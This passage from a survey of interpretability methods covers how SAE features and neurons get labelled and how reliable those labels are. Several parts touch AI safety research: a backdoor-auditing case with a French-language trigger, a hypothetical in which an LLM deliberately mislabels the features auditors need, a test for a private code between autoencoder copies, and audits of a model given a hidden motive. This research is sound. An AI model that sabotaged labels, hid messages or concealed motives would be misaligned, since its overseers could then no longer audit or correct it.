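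Their ablation experiment is better evidence. They took features that passed the filter, switched each one off on the text that activates it most, and measured how much the logit of its top token changed. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 depending on the layer. For comparison, they switched off features that failed the filter but fired at the same place and had decoder vectors of similar length. This changed that logit by only about 0.02 to 0.13.

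Some of that gap is inevitable, since there was no reason to expect the second feature to affect the first one's token. But the passing features also changed the whole next-token distribution far more, with a median KL divergence of 0.016 to 0.38, compared with at most 0.005. So when a projection is coherent, the feature usually affects the listed token, at least where it fires most strongly.

### How labels from weights mislead

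The easiest mistake is to read a feature's output list as a list of its triggers. Bloom and Lin found a feature that promotes boys' names but often fires on punctuation after words like "he" and "his". "Boys' names" is also too narrow a description of its output, since the feature promotes "Mr" and suppresses words related to women. Most of the token detectors that Voita and colleagues found in OPT suppress the tokens that trigger them, so their triggers would appear at the bottom of the list.

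*LLM Forensics* (2026) gives an example from a search for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The trigger made an 8-billion-parameter model answer in French. In layer 31, the best feature for detecting the trigger had a recall of 95% but a precision of only 19%, and its projection consisted mostly of common French words. Amplifying the top features produced French answers at most 3% of the time, and removing them didn't stop the backdoor. The features appear to activate when the model is about to write French, whatever the reason. The token list described the best feature's direction reasonably well, but an auditor who labeled that feature "backdoor trigger" would be wrong about both what activates it and what it does.

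The earlier a feature's layer, the less informative its direct effect on the logits, because more layers follow that can change its contribution. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) applies the logit lens to whole residual vectors and finds that tokens outside the 1,000 most common dominate the top predictions in early layers. Those tokens make up nearly all of the vocabulary, so random picks would give roughly the same result. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) calls the tokens for SAE features "lexical hints" and shows better hints in layer 24 than in layer 12, such as "silent, silence, quiet" where the answer requires that idea, but it illustrates this with only two prompts.

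Models like Gemma use the same token matrix for input and output, so an early feature's output list can resemble its input. The list may then be coherent because it names what triggers the feature. Such features can still affect the output. In layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B, switching off a feature with a readable list changed its top token's logit by a median of 1.36.

*Interference.* Superposition makes the vectors of unrelated features overlap slightly, which is probably why "Penh" appears at the top of a projection for "all". The weights alone don't show which connections matter when the model reads real text. One remedy is to give more weight to pairs of features that often fire together, but counting those pairs brings back the need for a corpus, and the result depends on which one is used.

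Every vector has ten highest-scoring tokens, even if it represents a feature that no word expresses. Positional features are an obvious example. Other such features direct the model's attention, the mechanism that lets one token draw information from earlier ones. Each attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens to determine how much to draw from each. Liu and Deng multiplied features' decoder vectors by the next layer's query and key matrices, and found features that strongly change which tokens a token attends to or how much attention it receives.

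Switching off features that had scored highly as queries typically changed the target head's attention at least 43 times as much as switching off comparable features. For keys, the typical ratio was between 9 and 37. In Gemma, features without a readable token list tended to affect attention more than those with one. Discarding every feature with an incoherent list would therefore remove many that help determine which earlier words the model uses.

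## Clustering, and matching features to labeled concepts

Some features have no readable token list because they respond to several things, or to something that no single word expresses. A researcher can group one feature's activating texts to look for separate meanings, group many features and name each group once, or compare each feature with a prepared list of concepts and keep the best match. The concepts in a prepared list already have names, but groups must be named separately, usually by an LLM.

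### Grouping one feature's texts by subject

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, take 1,000 web excerpts of 512 tokens from the top 1% of a feature's activations. A sentence encoder turns each excerpt into a vector $e(x)$. A standard procedure called k-means then chooses $k$ centers, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups settle. It tries to minimize

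$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x \in C_j}\lVert e(x) - \mu_j\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the center of cluster $C_j$. Up to this point no LLM has written anything. Gemini 1.5 Pro then names each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. Smaller models produced generic names.

The number of clusters is always five, so even a feature with one meaning gets five names. Kopf and colleagues distinguish features with one meaning from those with several by how similar the names are. For one neuron, almost all of the five names mentioned units of time. Another neuron, which earlier work had called "possibly monosemantic", got names about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

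They scored each name by how well the feature's activations distinguish between control texts and texts generated from the name. A score of 0.5 is chance. The last column shows one label per feature from earlier methods.

| Features | Best of five names | Average of five names | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
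| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Picking the best of five scores raises the result even when the names are meaningless. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons names that belonged to other neurons, the average score was 0.52, but the best of five reached 0.65, as high as a single real label. The clusters still seem to add something for those neurons, since 0.85 is well above 0.65. For SAE features, even the best name scores close to chance. This may be partly because the published formula counts a tie as a failure, and sparse features often tie at zero. If 14% of comparisons were ties, a useless name would score 0.43.

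Text clustering also has the same weakness as embedding scores, because the vectors mostly reflect a text's subject. Excerpts containing "don't stop" might be split into clusters about cooking, traffic and music, even though one rule explains them all. Two unrelated triggers that both occur in recipes might end up in the same cluster.

The number of meanings also depends on the method. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) uses LLM agents to write a broad explanation, break it into single conditions, and cluster the conditions. It reports about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but fewer than 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. It is hard to tell how much of that difference comes from the neurons rather than the method. A sensible precaution is to repeat the clustering with another encoder and another $k$, and to trust only the groups that recur.

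### Grouping texts by what made the feature fire

CircuitLens, the companion to WeightLens, ignores the subject of a text and looks at the parts of the model that caused the activation. Golimblevskaia and colleagues sample 100 activating texts per feature from across its activation range. For each text, they list the earlier transcoder features and attention heads that contributed unusually strongly. Through one head, an earlier token $s$ contributes

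$$\alpha_{ts}\,(\mathbf{e} \cdot W_{OV}\mathbf{r}_s)$$

to the feature's activation at token $t$. Here $\alpha_{ts}$ is the head's attention from $t$ to $s$, $\mathbf{r}_s$ is the residual stream at $s$, $W_{OV}$ is the matrix the head applies to what it copies, and $\mathbf{e}$ is the feature's encoder vector. The list records each head together with the distance between the two tokens. Causes that appear in too few of the texts drop out.

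The similarity of two texts with cause lists $S_A$ and $S_B$ is their Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A \cup S_B|}.$$

Suppose "Don't stop stirring" has three causes: an earlier "stop" feature, a head that reads the previous token, and a cooking feature. "Don't stop at the lights" has the same first two causes, but its third is a traffic feature. The texts share two of the four distinct causes, so $J = 0.5$, even though an encoder would probably separate them by subject.

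The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups texts that have enough close neighbors and leaves isolated texts out as outliers. The user doesn't have to set the number of clusters, but does have to decide how close texts must be to count as neighbors. For one feature that fires on color words, a distance setting of 0.8 puts all the texts in a single cluster. At 0.7, texts about white clothes form one cluster and texts about green or black containers form another, while white flowers, a grey mouse and a blue frock are outliers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues used 0.7 throughout and found an average of 1.05 clusters per feature in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B and 4.5 in layer 7. The layer 7 average probably overstates the number of meanings, because this setting can split one meaning into several clusters.

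CircuitLens still uses an LLM to name each cluster, and a second call merges the names into one sentence, which can blur the meanings that the clustering separated. But the LLM sees only fragments of text, because CircuitLens first deletes every token except those on which the feature fired and those that contributed to its firing. A reader could use these fragments directly as a label. For one layer 12 feature, the fragments showed that it fires on things the text has already mentioned, and that words like "the", "this" and "former" help cause it to fire. The tokens on which it fired showed no clear pattern on their own.

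Averaged over ten layers, CircuitLens descriptions scored 0.60 on FADE's clarity measure, against 0.43 for MaxAct* labels from the same large dataset. Purity was almost equal, at 0.64 and 0.62. CircuitLens's scores fell to 0.40 for clarity and 0.44 for purity with a dataset about a hundred times smaller and examples from the whole activation range. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of clustering from that of deleting irrelevant tokens. The analysis takes about 29 seconds per feature on an A100, a data-center graphics card, so it isn't a quick substitute for an LLM-written label.

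### Giving a group of features one name

Features can form groups too, and each member can then inherit the group's name. One way to find groups is by direction, putting features together if their decoder vectors have a high cosine similarity. Another is by co-activation. Winnicki and colleagues count a feature as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there passes a threshold, and score each pair as

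$$J_{ab} = \frac{C_{ab}}{C_{aa} + C_{bb} - C_{ab}},$$

where $C_{ab}$ is the number of sentences containing both features, and $C_{aa}$ and $C_{bb}$ are the numbers containing each. If one feature is present in 40 sentences, the other in 60, and both in 30, the score is 30/70, or 0.43. The choice of unit matters a lot. Two features that each appear somewhere in every chapter would score a perfect 1 by chapter, even if they never shared a sentence.

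The features' activity on the biology textbook reproduced its division into chapters and subchapters. This is partly a result of the earlier filter, which took into account whether a feature was concentrated in particular chapters. When the graph for a sentence becomes too crowded to read, the researchers collapse groups of features into single labeled nodes.

Group names are useful for browsing but usually too general to describe individual members. Kopf and colleagues sorted their neuron descriptions into 50 groups, which Gemini gave names such as "Events and Activities" and "Positive Experiences". If a group called "colors" contains eight features that each fire on a different, equally common color, the label "colors" has perfect recall for each feature but a precision of only 1/8.

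Clustering features by co-activation puts some unrelated ones together, such as those for opening and closing quotation marks, and misses some related ones. With feature absorption, for example, the "math" and "algebra" features will rarely fire on the same token. Their decoder vectors may still point in similar directions, so both co-activation and decoder similarity are worth checking.

### Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect

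Choosing labels from a fixed list began with image models. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colors, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. For each unit $k$, they marked the 0.5% of image positions with the strongest activations and enlarged this map to the size of the image. They then compared the marked area $M_k(x)$ with the area $L_c(x)$ that shows concept $c$:

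$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

This score is intersection over union (IoU). The unit gets the concept with the highest score, provided that score exceeds 0.04. This cutoff is lenient. Since IoU equals $F_1/(2 - F_1)$, an IoU of 0.04 corresponds to an $F_1$ of about 0.08.

Human raters judged the labels against each unit's most activating image patches. They accepted 37% of the labels in the first layer of one network and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% of labels written by people. These figures cover only units that people had already been able to interpret.

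*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that few units pass even the 4% cutoff, that the best published examples reach only 30%, and that about three quarters of the concepts match no unit. It also objects that overlap doesn't show whether the network uses the unit for that concept. In the method's favor, when Bau and colleagues replaced a layer's units with random mixtures of them, the number of distinct concepts with a match fell by 80%. Arbitrary directions therefore match concepts less well than real units do, whereas in BERT the top sentences for random directions looked just as meaningful as those for real units.

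Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for labeled images. CLIP is a network trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar vectors. They used it to compare every image with every word on a list, and then looked for the word that best fits the images that activate a neuron. In its basic form, the score for word $t$ is

$$\sum_{x \in B} \log p(t \mid x) - \lambda \log p(t).$$

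$B$ contains the most activating images, $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability CLIP gives the word $t$ for image $x$, and $p(t)$ is how well the word fits the layer's neurons in general. The second term penalizes words that fit everything, much as TF-IDF does. The version that worked best gives the top 100 images slightly different weights. Labeling five layers of a common image classifier took under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. The method doesn't use an LLM to write the labels, but it relies on CLIP, another opaque network, to determine what each word covers.

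Each neuron in a classifier's final layer stands for a known class, so its label can be checked against the class name. With the 1,000 class names as candidate labels, CLIP-Dissect labeled 95% of these neurons exactly right. Replacing its score with plain cosine similarity, on the same images and candidates, reduced that to 16%. On a scale where identical text scores 1, the labels' similarity to the true names was 0.97 when the candidates were the class names, 0.53 when they were 20,000 common English words and 0.42 when they were Broden's concepts. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, Oikarinen and Weng judged 65.5% of the descriptions a good match.

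### When the right concept isn't on the list

Every feature has a best match on the list of concepts, even if none of them fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses a neuron that fires on pets to illustrate how scores treat alternative labels. Of six pictures, two show dogs and the others show a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
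|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If "pet" is missing from the list, IoU selects "dog" and recall selects "animal", and both look like reasonable matches. Something similar may have happened in Network Dissection, where the method labeled a unit "crosswalk" and a person had labeled it "horizontal lines".

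*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of concepts but lets an LLM propose more, which it tests on generated images. On average, about a quarter of the concepts it found were missing from the predefined lists. One neuron was first labeled "pool table" but responded more strongly to weightlifting. LINE also beats CLIP-Dissect on *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for textual explanations of neurons, with an average AUROC of 0.95 against 0.84. That gap probably overstates LINE's advantage, because CoSy also uses generated images.

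A listed concept can also match badly because several features share it. If four features each fire on a different quarter of the texts about baseball and on nothing else, each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an $F_1$ of 0.4. A strict cutoff could reject all four, although together they cover the concept perfectly.

### Turning SAE features into probes

In May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* applied list matching to SAE features in Gemma 2 9B. The list consists of the tags that users attach to posts on eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums. Each feature serves as a probe, meaning a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. For post $i$ with $T_i$ tokens, the share of tokens on which feature $f$ fires is

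$$F_{i,f} = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{j=1}^{T_i}\mathbf{1}[z_{i,j,f} > 0],$$

and the probe predicts the tag if $F_{i,f} > \tau$. The method tries 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and keeps the one with the highest calibrated $F_1$:

$$F_1^c = \max_\tau \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}FP + FN}.$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. With $\pi_0$ set to 0.001, the calibrated $F_1$ is the $F_1$ the probe would have if one post in 1,000 had the tag, which makes scores for common and rare tags comparable. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and the probe flags 60 of them and 20 posts without the tag. The ordinary $F_1$ is 0.67, and the calibrated $F_1$, which counts each false alarm about ten times, is 0.33.

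Such a heavy penalty for false alarms seems odd, because users often omit tags that would fit, so some apparent false alarms are correct. The researchers say the penalty raises the threshold, so that the probe responds only to posts that discuss the topic at length.

The method excludes tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little effect on the output, then keeps the 50 best tag-feature pairs for each forum. With eleven forums, it can therefore label at most 550 of a layer's 131,000 features. The lowest threshold also excludes any feature that never fires on more than 5% of a post's tokens, which would rule out a feature for "stop" after "don't".

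To check the labels, the researchers amplified each feature while the model followed 20 instructions, and an LLM rated the responses. On several forums, the features steered the model about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, and better than random features with Neuronpedia's labels. Telling the model to include the topic worked better still. The researchers tuned their settings on one layer and seven forums, and the results broadly held on a second layer and the other four forums. They did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

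Steering is a demanding test of a label because labels are matched using only what activates a feature, while steering measures how the feature affects the model's output. Amplifying the "dinosaur" feature made the model propose dinosaur names for a YouTube channel about graduate school applications. Other labels were slightly off. The "cavalry" feature turned "The chicken is ready to eat" into a sentence about a horse, the "training" feature filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", and the "equipment" feature produced advice about shoes. All three got a concept rating of zero. The researchers attribute the "cavalry" and "training" ratings to errors by the LLM judge, but those labels could also be the closest available tags for features that represent horses and muscle growth.

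### Matches that arise by chance

Comparing 50,000 features with 100 concepts produces 5 million pairs, and some will match by luck. Suppose that in a dataset of 1,000 texts, each concept applies to five texts and each feature fires on five random ones. No feature has any real connection to a concept. The probability that a given pair shares exactly three texts is

$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}\binom{995}{2}}{\binom{1000}{5}} \approx 6.0 \times 10^{-7}.$$

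Multiplied by 5 million, that gives about three pairs with an $F_1$ of 0.6. Anyone who sorted the pairs by score would find these at the top of the list, looking like decent labels. A larger dataset with the same proportions makes such accidents much weaker:

| Texts in dataset | Texts per concept and per feature | Shared texts | $F_1$ | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 992 |
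| 1,000 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.7 |

This is a good reason to require at least 50 posts per tag. But trying 19 thresholds for each pair gives it more opportunities to match by chance.

The surest remedy is to test the selected pairs on texts that weren't used to select them, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends for any label. On 1,000 new texts, each of the three accidental pairs has a 2.5% chance of sharing at least one text, while a real match with an $F_1$ of 0.6 would typically share about three again.

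Testing on new texts from the same source won't reveal a match that is stable but wrong. In text from a sports forum, a feature for American spelling might match "baseball" in both halves of the data. Catching this error requires a different corpus or an intervention like the steering test.

### Searching the whole vocabulary

Token-space gradient descent uses the longest list of all, the complete vocabulary of a language model. Schulz and Fallows give every token a number in a vector $\mathbf{v}$ and convert the numbers into probabilities $\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}(\mathbf{v})$. They insert the corresponding mixture of token embeddings into a prompt, where it takes the place of the label. Llama 3 8B then predicts whether each word in a text is an example of that label. Gradient descent adjusts $\mathbf{v}$ to reduce

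$$L = L_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_{\text{ent}}\,H(\mathbf{p}) + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\mathbf{p} \,\|\, \mathbf{q}).$$

$L_{\text{acc}}$ measures how far the predictions are from the feature's real activations. The entropy $H(\mathbf{p})$ is lowest when all the probability is on one token, which a person can read, unlike a mixture of hundreds of tokens. The last term favors tokens to which Llama assigns high probability at that point in the prompt, with $\mathbf{q}$ denoting Llama's probabilities.

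Schulz and Fallows tested the method on invented features with values of 0 or 1, not on real SAE features, and adjusted the settings for each case. A feature for animals got the label "animal" after about 500 steps, and one for digits and number words got "number". For a feature for Chinese text, the search produced the Chinese word for "Chinese", although the prompt was in English.

A feature for mammals was first labeled "animal". The training texts contained few other animals, so the broader label was penalized very little, as with "stop" when the test has no hard negatives. After Schulz and Fallows added more non-mammal animals, the label became "mamm", which is correct but needs some interpretation. A feature for palindromes, words that read the same in both directions, was labeled "a". Llama couldn't recognize palindromes reliably even when it had the right label.

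Part of the motivation for the method is safety. An LLM that writes labels could deliberately give poor ones to the features an auditor most needs to understand, so the method uses gradient descent to produce the labels instead. But the search still relies on an LLM's predictions, and deliberately wrong predictions could also mislead the search.

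## What LLM-written explanations add, and how often they are wrong

Judging simple labels requires knowing how often LLM-written explanations are wrong. A keyword list that is wrong for a third of features is a good choice if LLM explanations are wrong for half, but not if they are nearly always right. Estimates since 2023 differ a lot, partly because they cover different units and partly because some test only what makes a unit fire.

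### GPT-4 on the neurons of GPT-2 XL

In the best-known early test, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues covered only explanations that had already scored well. Bills and colleagues had scored GPT-4's explanations by simulation, and Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 (the top 0.6%) that scored 0.8 or more. They sampled 300 of these and treated each as a claim that the neuron fires on every string the explanation covers and on nothing else.

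To find false predictions, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each. To find omissions, they searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and dropped the faulty and ambiguous ones.

The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". The labels still carried some information, since pairing them with random neurons gave an $F_1$ of zero.

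GPT-4's own score barely helped to tell which of the 300 labels were reliable. Its correlation with $F_1$ was only 0.1, partly because all 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation. Combining neurons with similar labels didn't help much either. A probe trained on 16 of them reached an $F_1$ of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for one trained on 16 random neurons from the same layer.

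The causal results, from the swapping test described earlier, were worse. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change GPT-2 XL's answer to "The year after 2023 is" from 2024 to 2001. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron had this effect. They then swapped the activations of larger groups of neurons with similar labels, on tasks such as converting units, choosing a verb tense and naming a capital. On most tasks, groups chosen by GPT-4's labels did about as well as random groups, and only the neurons with labels about numbers did better.

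A simple statistic was better than the labels at identifying neurons with a causal effect. Huang and colleagues ranked neurons by how strongly they fired on the relevant tokens and how weakly they fired on others. In the first layer, the top 20% by this ranking accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The ranking had an unfair advantage because it used the test inputs, but the result shows that neurons with an effect existed and that GPT-4's labels mostly failed to identify them.

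These figures are mostly out of date as a measure of LLM explainers, because GPT-4 was describing polysemantic neurons from their strongest examples. Later pipelines mostly label SAE features, show the explainer weaker activations as well, and test its labels on more texts where the feature doesn't fire. The causal result is less dated, because in the 2025 output test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, labels from top-activating examples still did little better than chance for some kinds of feature.

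### Better scores on SAE features

Paulo and colleagues' labels for features of Gemma 2 9B had median scores of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 for a label taken from another feature. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.63 on detection, and another quarter scored above 0.85. Labels for neurons scored significantly lower, even when Paulo and colleagues made the neurons sparser by counting only the most active ones on each token.

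A label with a balanced accuracy of 0.76 can have a precision below 1% if its feature rarely fires. For example, the label might accept 60% of the texts that activate the feature and 8% of the rest. If the feature fires in one text in 1,000, then in a million texts the label correctly accepts 600 of the 1,000 that activate it and wrongly accepts 79,920 others. Some of these errors would come from the LLM that applies the label rather than from the label itself, but anyone who used the two together to search a corpus would get both kinds.

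Larger explainers write better labels, but only up to a point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored little higher than Llama 3.1 70B's, and both scored about the same as labels written by a person. Paulo and colleagues had tuned their prompts for Llama, which may have lowered Claude's scores. EleutherAI earlier found that open models were somewhat worse than closed ones at this task. Size clearly matters for small explainers, since a 1-billion-parameter model did worse than TF-IDF keywords in Puri and colleagues' tests.

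Other changes to the prompt made little difference. Asking Llama to reason step by step took much longer and didn't improve the scores, while listing the activation strengths raised the scores by about 0.01. Drawing examples from the whole activation range had a larger effect, as the earlier comparison showed.

### An expert did slightly worse

A low score could result from a bad explainer or from a unit that is hard to describe. Choi and colleagues tried to separate the two by having people write descriptions as well. Four experts wrote trial descriptions, and the highest scorer, a member of the team, then described 100 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The expert was given the same top examples as the explainer and could revise a description after seeing its simulation score. On new texts, the explainer's descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, and the explainer's scored higher for 75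 of the 100 neurons.

The comparison favored the explainer in two ways. It wrote 25 drafts per neuron and kept the best, while the expert wrote three on average. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions from a similar explainer. When Choi and colleagues replaced the simulator with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B, the gap shrank, with the explainer scoring 0.38 and the expert 0.34, a difference still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). Most of the test texts were top-activating too, so the result is evidence of parity at describing a neuron's strongest activations but little evidence about the weaker ones.

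The extra drafts are a large part of what the method adds, because a single draft can be badly wrong. These are five that GPT-4o mini wrote for one neuron in the last layer, in shortened form:

| Draft | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
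| Specific marked terms, especially technical ones | 0.04 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

The theme in the third draft comes from a coincidence of spelling, presumably that "stability" contains "stab". Without the scores, a reader would probably find this draft the most convincing. A list of the tokens the feature fires on would have been enough to rule it out at a glance.

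### What a sentence can express

The clearest advantage of a sentence over a token list is that it can describe what different words have in common. Paulo and colleagues labeled one feature that fires on "experienced", "skilled", "knowledgeable" and "qualified". Their label for it is adjectives describing a person's expertise, which correctly suggests that the feature might also fire on "proficient". With only a token list, readers would have to work out the shared meaning themselves.

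A sentence can also describe context that a token list can't. Another label describes a pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue, and it scored 0.90 and 0.82 on the two main tests. A list of the tokens the feature fires on would contain only ordinary pronouns and wouldn't show why it ignores most other uses of them.

Stating exceptions is easy in English, but explainers rarely have the evidence to do it. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature. The label "words beginning with *sta*, except *state*" is short and exact. A standard explainer is unlikely to write it, because it is given only texts that activate the feature, and a missing word is hard to notice. It would need hard negatives in the prompt, or the two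 features side by side. One of the paper's experts spotted the problem by comparing the two features.

### What a sentence adds wrongly

LLM-written labels can be vague. One of Paulo and colleagues' labels begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers most nouns in English. It still scored 0.68 on one test, although only 0.56 on the other. More than 30% of the labels from Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta or cheese. They also cite "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. A token list containing only a period excludes question marks, and a search of the activation records will show if that is wrong.

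*Labels for features without a clear meaning.* Paulo and colleagues prompt the explainer to end with an interpretation and don't invite it to answer that there is no pattern, so it writes a label for every feature. Given an SAE with random, untrained weights, it produced labels with a median fuzzing score of 0.55, barely above the 0.51 for mismatched labels. Scoring catches most of these, but a reader who sees only the label gets no warning, whereas a token count for the same feature would show no clear pattern.

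An LLM that scores labels may share the errors of the LLM that wrote them. Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and scored the labels in most of Paulo and colleagues' tests. If it mistakenly sees a theme in the activating texts, it may see the same theme in new texts and accept them for the wrong reason. In the medical search comparison, keywords overtook LLM labels when a model that had not written those labels did the scoring. Using several explainers helps only if they make different mistakes, and models trained on much the same text may well make the same ones.

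### How three experts sorted 16,384 labels

Kim and colleagues built *DECODE* to find out whether a bad label comes from the explainer or the feature. It covers all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, reviewers see activating texts from four bands of activation strength and explanations from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They also see scores and the points on which the explanations agree. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting features into five categories. They sorted 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest.

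| Category | Problem | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | None | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The texts share no clear pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The explanations omit a shared spelling or word part | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The explanations omit a shared topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

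By these counts, 45% to 51% of features have a good explanation. Explainer errors account for only 5% to 9%, and nearly all the other failures come from features with no visible pattern. If that is right, a better explainer would fix few labels, and keywords would fail on most of the same features.

The totals are rough, though, because they depend almost entirely on the classifier. Kim and colleagues checked the classifier's labels against 233 features that Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the researchers had labeled separately. The experts' own judgments had a macro-$F_1$ (the average $F_1$ over the five categories) of 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's had 0.23 to 0.29. These features were harder than average because the system had directed the experts to ambiguous cases, so the classifier may do better on the rest. The "noisy" category is also broad, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that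 polysemantic features and features best described by their effect on the output might deserve their own categories.

Automatic scores alone identified only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and passed 58% of them as well-explained, while the experts identified 67% to 87% in their sessions. The cutoff for passing was lenient, an average score of 0.35 on tests where guessing gives 0.5. A stricter cutoff would catch more noisy features but reject more good labels. However, the experts accepted only 55% to 75% of the well-explained features, compared with 84% for the scores. Each expert's judgments alone gave a macro-$F_1$ between 0.37 and 0.41. Pooling all three experts' judgments raised it to 0.62, mostly because more features then had a human judgment.

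The order in which reviewers read the evidence affected their decisions. Expert 2 read the explanations first and saw that they agreed on "missing". The expert then found few matches for that idea in the texts, so the label seemed wrong. Later, the expert noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two other features. The other two experts looked for a pattern in the texts before reading any explanation, and neither reversed a decision in this way. One of them also found shared spellings easier to overlook than shared meanings, which is a good reason to put a token count next to the sentences.

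### Natural language autoencoders

The explainers so far have read texts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, reads the activation vector itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* $V$ receives an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ in place of one token in its prompt and writes a few paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* $R$ sees only that text and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the error

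$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(V(\mathbf{h})) \rVert^2,$$

and the usual measure of success is the share of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the verbalizer and the reconstructor first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This training gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for text that helps the reconstructor, which raises the FVE to 0.6 to 0.8.

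The objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the text describes something the model uses. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a second line to rhyme with "grab it", the NLA's text mentioned "rabbit". They changed this to "mouse", edited the related words to match, and converted both versions back into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's activation changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

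Many details in the NLA's explanations are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to verify individual claims. False details may survive training because they do little harm to the reconstruction when the theme is right. These checks cover only claims about the text, and nobody has comparable ground truth for claims about the model's reasoning.

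NLAs can still give useful leads. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment with a model that researchers had given a hidden motive. Auditors without access to the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

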